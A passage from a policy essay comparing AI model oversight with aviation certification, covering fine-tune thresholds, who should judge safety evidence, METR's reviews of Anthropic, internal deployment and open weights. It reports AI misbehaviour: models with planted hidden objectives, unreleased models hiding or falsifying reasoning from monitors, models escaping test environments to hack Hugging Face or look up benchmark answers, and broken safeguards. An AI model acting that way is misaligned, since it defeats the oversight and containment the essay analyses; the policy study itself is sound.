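The insecure-code experiment was even smaller. Betley and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. If the 6,000 examples averaged 500 tokens each, the fine-tune took about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The original model was trained on about 18 trillion tokens before its extra training on code, so the fine-tune used less than one six-millionth as much computation.

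The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high. Its *General FAQ* explains that most people should be able to adapt a model without taking on a provider's duties. Even those who cross the threshold only have to document their own changes and new training data, not the whole model. This division of paperwork is reasonable, since a small firm that adapts a model to its own invoices has little to add to the original developer's documentation.

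One third of the original training computation is a poor threshold for deciding whether a modified model needs new safety checks. It measures how much computation the modifier used, but the regulator needs to know how the modification changed the model. The threshold also rises with the computation used to train the base model. A modification of 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed it for a base model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP but not for one trained with 6 × 10²⁵, so modifiers can use more computation on the larger and probably more capable model before new checks are required.

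Secrecy can also make the limit stricter. Modifiers often cannot find out how much computation was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it either, the law firm Freshfields explains, they should use a threshold of one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models. For the base model in the example, this would lower the threshold from 2 × 10²⁵ to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

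The guidelines leave some room for judgement. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the compute threshold as an indicative criterion, and the underlying test is still whether the model has changed significantly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and note that the approach may change. They do not bind the courts, but a modifier reading them today would reasonably conclude that a fine-tune using 10²¹ FLOP creates no new duties.

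### Anthropic's trigger

Anthropic's framework would require developers to publish documents rather than seek approval, and its test is based on the resulting model's abilities and safeguards. A covered developer would have to publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities, behaviour and test results, when it generally releases a model that is materially more capable, in at least one of the framework's four categories of catastrophic risk, than any it has deployed before. It would also have to publish one when it releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability.

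This would catch an update that used little compute but made a model much better at cyberattacks, and it would exempt one that used a lot of compute but only improved the model's poetry. It also gives the removal of a filter the same weight as a gain in ability, which a compute threshold cannot do. But Anthropic does not define "materially", and a developer eager to release a model might interpret the word in its own favor.

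Gradual improvement could also escape review. Ten updates might each be slightly better at finding security holes than the one before, so none would require a new system card. The remedy, as with weight increases in aviation, is to compare each update with the last version that had a full review.

An international group of aviation authorities has proposed that the FAA decide whether an altered product needs a new certificate by comparing it with a "reference type design", a version whose whole design had met an agreed set of requirements without exceptions. An advisory committee generally did not favour the idea and worried that tying the reference design to fixed application dates could delay safety improvements. AI developers would have less reason to object, because they can keep the old weights and run both versions through the same tests.

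The trigger applies only to the largest developers, which is its most serious gap for derivative models. A customer who fine-tunes a model would almost never meet the framework's financial thresholds.

### Four cases

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, trained its approved assistant with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how each rule would treat four models derived from that assistant if aviation's rule applied to AI.

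| Model | Changed-product rule | EU guideline | Anthropic's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's new version, with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training | Approval of a major change, or a new certificate if little of the old evidence still applies | Still the same model | New system card if materially more capable or less protected |
| A customer's fine-tune, using 10²¹ FLOP | Supplemental certificate, if the change is major | Customer does not become a provider | None for the customer |
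| A compressed copy made by an outsider | Supplemental certificate, if the change is major | Outsider does not become a provider | None for the outsider |
| A rival's model trained on Alder's answers | Its own type certificate | Rival is the provider of a separate model | System card only if the rival is a covered developer |

**The new version.** Alder should answer for its own update under any sensible rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that, under the EU's rules, further development by the original provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. Alder has added half as much computation again, which would make a customer a provider, but Alder just keeps the duties it already has, including keeping its documentation up to date. This rule works for assigning responsibility but would be bad for re-approval, because Alder could transform the model without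 ever needing a new decision. Aviation's rule is better for re-approval because it depends on the change rather than on who made it.

Who should answer for a customer's fine-tune depends on where it runs. If an accounting firm fine-tunes the assistant through Alder's service, Alder still has the weights, the filters and the tests. It could run a standard set of safety tests on every fine-tune before switching it on, and refuse any that failed. A regulator could approve that service once, with limits on what customers may change, instead of issuing thousands of supplemental certificates. Alder would answer for the tests and safeguards, and the firm would answer for its training data and its use of the model. Under Anthropic's framework, the developer's six-monthly risk report would cover all the models it serves to outsiders, which should include fine-tunes like this one.

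If Alder had published the weights, the firm could fine-tune them on its own computers without Alder knowing. Alder could not recall the weights or require tests. The firm should be responsible for what it changed, but it probably could not produce the evidence for a supplemental certificate by itself. A public testing service might help, particularly for fine-tunes that people plan to distribute widely. Alder should still be responsible for its decision to publish, including foreseeable changes that others might make to the model.

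Someone might merge a fine-tuned model that is good at chemistry with another that is good at planning long tasks, even though their makers tested only the separate models. Under FAA guidance, when a manufacturer incorporates several supplemental certificates into one design and they turn out to be incompatible, fixing the incompatibility can count as a further major change. Whoever merges two models should likewise have to test the combination.

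Developers often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which is a little like building the same wing from a different material. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 would shrink a model with 100 billion weights from about 200 gigabytes to 50. This requires little or no training, so a threshold based on training compute will miss it. The compressed model usually behaves much like the original, but small errors in billions of weights could affect which requests it refuses or make it less reliable on rare questions.

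The greater danger may come from where the copy runs. On a laptop, it would run without Alder's filters, monitoring or ability to ban users, so several assumptions behind the approval would no longer hold. If Alder itself released such a copy, that would probably meet Anthropic's test for weaker safeguards. Whoever distributes the copy should be responsible for it and repeat the tests. Alder could make this easier by testing a few compressed versions itself and publishing their digital fingerprints, so that users could choose a tested one.

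**The rival's model.** Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, can give it much of the other model's ability without copying any weights. The changed-product rule would not help the rival, because its model is a new design and Alder's test results describe a different set of weights. Alder's safeguards would not reliably carry over either, since the rival may have collected thousands of useful answers and no refusals.

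The rival might also copy traits that neither company noticed. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. The effect appeared when the two models shared a base, but generally not when their bases differed. It should therefore matter less for a rival that trains its own model from scratch than for a company that fine-tunes a published model on answers from another model built on the same base.

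Compute thresholds could miss the rival's model, because distillation can produce a capable model with little compute. If the rival used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it would be a provider under EU law, but its model would fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the law presumes systemic risk. The European Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Under Anthropic's framework, the rival would have no developer duties, regardless of its wealth.

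The rival should answer for its model, since it chose the training data and decided to release the result. Alder's responsibility should be narrower. Anthropic wants developers to watch for unauthorised distillation and to have channels for reporting it to the government and to one another. A regulator could learn from such a report that a small model might be more dangerous than its training compute suggests, and would then have a reason to test the model before release.

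## Developer self-assessment or independent findings

Someone has to decide whether the test evidence for a new or altered model is good enough. Aviation law separates showing that an aircraft meets the requirements from finding that it does, yet the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees make many of the findings. An AI regulator could accept the same compromise or assign the findings to people with no tie to the developer.

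### Four possible judges

Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, must show that its assistant gives novices little help with making a virus. The simplest arrangement is self-assessment, in which Alder runs the tests, decides whether the results are acceptable and is answerable if that decision is wrong. With delegated findings, Alder's employees still decide, but they do so on behalf of the regulator, which can withdraw their authority. The law could instead give the decision to government staff or to a licensed outside body, much as company law has auditors check a firm's accounts.

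| Who judges | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Best for its own model | Complete | None | Fastest | To courts and customers, usually after harm |
| Its staff, under delegated authority | Nearly as good | Complete, unless managers obstruct them | Weak without legal protection | Fast | To the regulator |
| A licensed outside body | Good in a few organisations | Whatever the law or the developer allows | Depends on who chooses and pays | Days to months | To the licensing agency, and to courts if it is liable |
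| The government | Strong on weapons, short of AI specialists | Whatever the law or the developer allows | Strong towards developers, weaker towards politicians | Depends on staffing | To courts and legislators, if it gives its reasons |

A small experiment suggests how much access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, as a customer would, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, but outside evaluators have often had little more access than the fourth team.

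A law could give outside evaluators access to a model's weights and training data. Independence is harder to legislate, because a salary, a friendship or the hope of being invited to evaluate again can put pressure on an evaluator.

### Delegated findings on the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators delegate because they have too much to check. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers' engineers also tend to know a new design better than any official does.

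Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks of it were adequate.

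In a 2020 report, investigators for the House Transportation Committee described several cases in which Boeing employees who made findings for the FAA failed to pass important safety information to the agency. Sometimes an employee raised a concern inside Boeing but did not take it to the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

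Delegation was only part of the problem, because Boeing also kept information from the FAA. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, but federal guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. The FAA would have lacked that result even if it had delegated none of the findings about MCAS.

Congress addressed both problems in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA now approves each employee a manufacturer selects to make findings, and these employees may speak to the agency directly. The law penalises managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on a new kind of critical feature, it must itself check the assumptions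 about how people will respond to that feature.

The reform has helped, but employees still depend on their employer. An expert panel created by the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect the pay and furlough ranking of the people making findings. The FAA can also take back delegated work, as it did in 2019 when it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. It began sharing that task with the company again only in September 2025.

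The shortage of officials is a weaker reason to delegate in AI than in aviation, at least for now. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough for a government to assess directly. Most delegated work in aviation uses methods that the FAA settled long ago. An Alder employee judging whether a model would deceive its supervisors would have to make a new kind of judgement about a new kind of system, which is a bigger obstacle to delegation. Congress told the FAA to look at similar work before delegating it.

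### A trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat

A company may choose and pay its own outside auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues measured the effect of this arrangement in a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator already licensed the auditors and limited how many years in a row they could audit the same plant, but these rules did not prevent false reports. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did, so the auditors caught at most about one offender in eight. Many of their readings fell just below the legal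 limit.

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, which changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- Independent engineers went back and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems in the same year, so the new system had not simply attracted more honest people. Plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

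Because the changes came as a package, the trial cannot show how much each contributed. This matters for AI because the repeat measurements are the hardest part to copy. An engineer can check an auditor's reading by putting a second probe into the chimney. A regulator could do much the same for a model's refusal rate, as in the fictional Heron case, by running its own requests. But if an evaluator reports that a model has no tendency to resist human control, nobody yet has a comparable way to check. Random assignment and a central fund would remove a reason for the evaluator to please the developer, but they would not reveal whether such a judgement was right.

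### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has several times publicly judged a developer's own safety findings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a 186-page self-assessment. One section covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's argument there has eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that it has thought of the threats that matter. In the same section, Claude, the model whose safety is in question, reviews the argument.

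Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. METR made small changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

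The reviewers' best guess was that, as Anthropic had concluded, the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

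An aviation-style regulator that shared METR's view would probably require Anthropic to improve its evidence before certifying the models, even if it thought them safe enough. Under Anthropic's own framework, the same review would not by itself stop anything, because the reviewers did not find a significant risk. The reviewers' reason for agreeing with Anthropic will also get weaker as models become more capable.

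In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. In a review published that May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this.

METR's tests before a release have been much quicker and shallower. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tasks, and judged it roughly in line with the trend, partly because of a little extra evidence from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from the company, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay METR, but could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

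An evaluator who relies on a developer's answers needs a reason to believe them. METR's *Progress Report* for the summer of 2025 describes a checklist of assurances that OpenAI completed for GPT-5, which made METR more confident in its test results. A statute could also make such answers more reliable by punishing false ones, as Anthropic proposes for misleading statements about required evaluations.

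### Embedded evaluators

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR now work in the company's offices. Сизов (2026) writes in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that they have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but it can still require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

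METR soon had to use that right. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. It then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July. But it thought that Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot check most of METR's reasons for disagreeing.

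Confidentiality would be less of a problem for a regulator with a legal right to the same data than it is for a nonprofit whose only power is to publish.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the group has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges says an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to withdraw from an audit. The criticism about authority seems more serious than the one about social ties. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that its staff speak their minds, but they could not stop a release by doing so.

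Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's conditions for evaluators, including expertise in frontier models and no equity in the company under evaluation. Anthropic has engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture. Late in 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. A firm can own no shares in a developer and still earn substantial revenue that depends on the developer's reputation, so a statutory test of independence would have to cover business partnerships too.

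Even an independent evaluator needs something definite to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra writes that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control and there are no settled methods for testing them. Financial auditors apply rules shared by thousands of others. Six people inside Anthropic are still working out what the rules should be, which is a good reason for them to publish as much of their reasoning as they can.

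### Government testers

Governments test frontier models too, mostly by agreement with the developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later turned into CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the two institutes cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

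Longer cooperation has produced more useful findings. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known technique could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. British testers had also sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

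The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of about £66 million a year, several times CAISI's, and more than 100 technical staff. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute said it had tested over 30 models and broken the safeguards of every system it tried. It also found that safeguards had improved, as its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general way past one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. A developer could not easily make that comparison, because it would need access to its rivals' unreleased products.

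Neither institute approves models or can make a developer cooperate. A government that wanted them to make binding findings would have to give them a right of access and many more specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that most people with the necessary skills have worked at frontier developers, so it recommends recusal rules and a waiting period before officials move to a company they have judged. It also thinks that sharing classified knowledge about weapons with the testers may be harder than gathering it, because the necessary clearances and channels are not in place.

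Government testers can also cause harm, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the UK institute's test. Anthropic would require anyone with privileged access to unreleased models to protect those models in proportion to the damage the models could do, and that rule should cover government laboratories.

Officials are answerable for a finding only if other people can see how they reached it. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. A developer that failed under secret criteria would struggle to show a court that the officials were wrong, and the public could not tell whether a model that passed had deserved to. Officials can publish the pass marks even though they have to keep some tests private so that developers cannot prepare for them.

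### Stopping developers from shopping for an evaluator

If Alder can choose among several outside bodies, it will be tempted to choose the least demanding one. Anthropic acknowledges this risk in its framework and suggests four remedies: licensing evaluators, rating them, assigning them at random and paying them from a common fund.

Licensing can exclude the plainly incompetent, but in Gujarat licensed auditors misreported pollution on a large scale. A licence helps more if the agency keeps checking the holder's work. ARI proposes that the government inspect private verifiers, as a federal board has inspected the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The government would also permanently carry out a share of the examinations itself, so that its staff stayed skilled enough to notice poor work.

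Anthropic suggests rating evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. That would discourage vague reports, though an evaluator can reason carefully and still miss the danger. It would be better to rate evaluators on whether they find known flaws. The regulator could give each one a model in which government researchers had planted a flaw, as in the hidden-objective experiment, and record who found it. This would be the nearest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat, although a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

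Random assignment prevents shopping, but it needs a pool of qualified bodies to draw from. With three evaluators and five developers, Alder would meet the same people every few releases and could still try to stay on good terms with them. ARI's plan therefore uses two bodies for each type of risk once the market is mature, one the developer picks and one the government assigns. If their findings differ markedly, the government investigates. The developer's chosen body then has a reason to be honest, since a lenient report would stand out against the assigned body's.

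A common fund stops a developer from withholding a fee or haggling over it. ARI adds a cap, adjusted to the size of the market, on the share of a verifier's revenue that may come from a single developer. The cap would have to be high if there were few developers. If five developers paid equal fees, a verifier that worked for all five and had no other business would get 20 percent of its revenue from each, and one that worked for two would get 50 percent from each.

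Developers may influence evaluators more through access than through money. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 without payment, but it still needed Anthropic to give it access. An evaluator who fears losing access has much the same reason to be lenient as one who fears losing a fee, and pooled funding would not remove that fear. A legal right of access to the models, the unredacted reports and the staff who wrote them, along with a guarantee that the developer cannot end an examination early, would probably protect independence more than any other rule.

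Liability would give verifiers another reason to be careful. ARI proposes shielding them partly from liability while government examiners check the same risks, and removing that protection once the public depends on the private findings. A favourable examination would never protect the developer from a lawsuit.

### Regulatory markets and notified bodies

A more radical proposal would let private bodies do much of the regulating. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government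 would revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the target.

This might bring in talent and money that a public agency could not attract. But it also lets developers shop for a lenient regulator, so the scheme depends on the government measuring outcomes well. Car crashes are common enough for the government to compare the records of different regulators' clients, but AI catastrophes are so rare that a lax private regulator could have a perfect record for years. By the time the government had grounds to revoke its licence, the damage would have happened. Schiff's MONITOR Act, which also relies on licensed private organisations, is safer in this respect only if officials examine the verifiers' methods as well as their results.

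The EU already uses both self-assessment and private certification for products, and its AI Act extends them to high-risk AI systems. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including hiring, credit and education, the provider checks its own system against the requirements and declares that it complies. Systems for biometric identification may need assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The provider can avoid this by following official European standards in full. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment, often by a notified body.

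The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. But for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public authority takes the notified body's place, apparently because European legislators did not want a private assessor to make the final decision.

The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV made eight visits in ten years, all announced in advance, and never inspected the company's business records or the implants. European rules for medical devices now require unannounced visits. An AI evaluator could do the equivalent cheaply by opening an ordinary customer account and testing the live service without telling the developer.

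General-purpose models face no conformity assessment of this kind, which the EU has private bodies carry out for narrower products. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code generally agree to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models. They may skip this step if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and find nobody qualified. The European Commission can also evaluate such a model itself or appoint experts to do it.

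### The case for self-assessment

Alder's engineers will always know more about its model than an evaluator who visits for ten days. They can test it throughout training, use data that the company could never share, and change the model on the day they find a problem. Outside approval may make them less careful if they start to treat it as the goal. It may also add less assurance than it appears to, because outside evaluators work largely from what the company gives them. On this view, a government should make the developer fully liable and leave the judgement to its engineers.

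Anthropic is a favourable case for testing the argument because it publishes long and fairly candid self-assessments. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between February and August 2026. The company also revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months.

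The company found that gap itself and disclosed it publicly, which counts in favour of self-assessment. But its own judgement had relied on the flawed safeguard for most of a year. Where METR disagreed with Anthropic's findings on automated research, Anthropic's were the more reassuring. Reviewers look for overconfidence, so a few cases cannot establish how biased developers are, but they show that a capable and well-meaning company makes mistakes that outsiders can catch. In one earlier review, METR's questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about how training might affect their ability to monitor a model's reasoning.

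Liability does not solve the problem either, because a catastrophe could cost more than any developer is worth. The good arguments for self-assessment explain why the developer should show compliance by running most of the tests, assembling the evidence and signing it, as an aircraft manufacturer does, but not why it should also decide that the evidence suffices. At OpenAI, some testers felt that something was off about the GPT-4o update, but the people who overruled them also wanted to release it.

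### Which findings to delegate

A finding is fairly safe to delegate if somebody else can repeat it cheaply and if a mistake is easy to reverse.

| Finding | Who could make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the approved one | The developer's authorised staff | Anyone with the file can check its fingerprint |
| A routine filter update stays within an approved plan | The developer's authorised staff | The tests are automatic, and the old filter is ready |
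| The model refuses known attacks often enough | A licensed outside body | The pass mark is fixed, and officials can rerun a sample |
| The weights are secure against theft | A licensed outside body, with government break-in attempts | The skills exist, but a theft is irreversible |
| The model gives little help with biological or nuclear weapons | The government | The best evidence may be classified |
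| The model would not resist human control | The government, with published outside reviews | No settled method exists, so officials must weigh arguments |
| The requirements are sufficient and the remaining risk is acceptable | The government | This decides how much danger the public must bear |

ARI would start with government examiners doing all the work and move compliance checks to private bodies only in areas where enough of them had proved competent. The FAA did the reverse on the 737 MAX, delegating much of the work before it understood MCAS, the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

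Evaluators need not wait for a release to make some of these findings. METR (2026) considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than a separate review of each model at launch. Regular assessments would suit findings about security, monitoring and the honesty of internal reporting, since these change less from one model to the next. Evaluators could then spend the short time before a launch on what is new in the model.

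Delegated authority should also end when the system it covers changes. Boeing gave MCAS much more power to move the tail after the FAA had first considered it, and key FAA certification engineers later told the inspector general that they had not known about the change. If Alder's staff can approve filter updates for a chat assistant, they should lose that authority as soon as Alder lets the assistant run programs, until the regulator has examined the new system for itself.

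## Internal use, open weights and foreign models

A release gate covers only the models that developers submit, whoever makes the findings. It does not cover a model that its developer keeps for internal use, and a foreign developer may never apply. The regulator can also lose control of an approved model if the developer publishes its weights.

### Danger before release

In July 2026, two unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face's analysis found that they carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). A rule that applied only at release would not have covered these models.

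An unreleased model can be more dangerous than the version customers get. Its safeguards may be unfinished, or staff may switch them off for tests. It may also have access to the company's code and to the systems that train its successors, and a misaligned model could tamper with both. But only employees can use it, and the company can monitor all of them. A release gate is therefore much better at preventing misuse by customers than loss of control, which could happen before the company applies for approval.

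Mills (2026) reported in a November Axios article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. In internal tests, the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or falsified it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

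An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

Employees were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A release gate could make that option more attractive, because a company whose model failed could still use it privately. Mills describes a variant in which the public would benefit from such models through products for business, science and mathematics. A law would have to specify whether selling these products counts as a release, because a gate that ignored such sales would be easy to avoid. For example, a drug company could send Alder, the fictional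 developer, a problem and get back a design for a molecule, using the model's abilities without having access to the model.

### An experimental certificate for models

Aviation regulators let prototypes fly before approval under an experimental certificate. This certificate is more like a permit to use a model internally than a permit for a training run, the comparison made in the first section, because the prototype and the internally used model both already exist.

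The eCFR's *Airworthiness Certificates* requires a short application that states the purpose of the experiment, how long it will take and where the aircraft will fly, and includes drawings or photographs. After inspecting the aircraft, the FAA can ask for anything else it needs to protect the public. Most of the protection comes from limits on the flying, which the table pairs with possible limits on an unreleased model. The flight limits are from *Airworthiness Certificates*, the eCFR's *Flight test areas*, Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates* and a summary by the law firm Shackelford.

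| Limit on an experimental aircraft | Possible limit on an unreleased model |
|---|---|
| Test flights only over open water or sparsely populated areas, with light air traffic | Tests only on isolated computers |
| An assigned area until the operator shows that the aircraft is controllable | No internet access until the model has passed tests without it |
| No flights for another purpose, and no airline service | No use for company work under a permit for testing |
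| A warning to passengers and control towers | A warning to staff, and to anyone whose systems the model will touch |
| Normally at least 50 hours of flying before sales demonstrations | A period of monitored internal use before customers see a preview |
| Three years at most for research, then renewal | A few months, then renewal |

The ban on other purposes would burden an AI developer the most, because an unreleased model can do valuable work immediately, whereas a prototype airliner earns no fares. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Developers would strongly resist a rule that kept such a model idle.

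One compromise would be to issue two permits. Alder could get the first quickly and use it only to test the model on isolated computers. It would need the second to let the model write the company's software or help with research. To get the second permit, Alder would have to show that the weights are secure and that its monitoring catches most attempts at sabotage when engineers tell the model to try. *Certified Safe* is stricter and would require full certification for internal deployment.

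AI models are also harder to isolate during testing than a prototype airplane, which can be tested over open water and stays where its pilot flies it. OpenAI's models got out of an environment that the company had meant to be closed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. A regulator should therefore require the developer to prove that a model is isolated, and have outsiders try to break the isolation. It would also need inspectors or regular filings, such as those ARI proposes, to find out what a company was running.

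### Why recalls fail for open weights

The FAA can ground a fleet because it knows where the aircraft are. Owners must register their aircraft, make them available for inspection on request and surrender the airworthiness certificate if the agency suspends it. Nobody keeps a register of copies of a model's weights. If Alder published a model's weights and then discovered that the model was dangerous, it could delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same. Honest users might also delete their copies, but attackers would keep theirs.

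This affects how sure a regulator should be before it allows publication. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a dangerous flaw the tests missed. If Alder offers the model as a service, it might notice the harm and withdraw the model after 10 days. If Alder publishes the weights, attackers might use them for two years, or 73 times as long. Assuming the same harm per day, the regulator would have to reduce the chance of a missed flaw to about 0.07 percent to keep the expected harm the same.

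The figures are invented, but no existing test of a frontier model could support that much confidence in its safeguards. In practice, the developer would have to show that the model falls well short of the dangerous ability even without safeguards. Evaluators would need to turn off the filters and train the model further on the dangerous task before testing it, as an attacker could. They should also leave a margin, because better software can make a published model more capable later.

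Few open models would need such tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, describes an open model that runs on a phone without a signal and helps farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves.

Developers of the most capable models could offer them as a service before publishing the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In the meantime, the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined the model together. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

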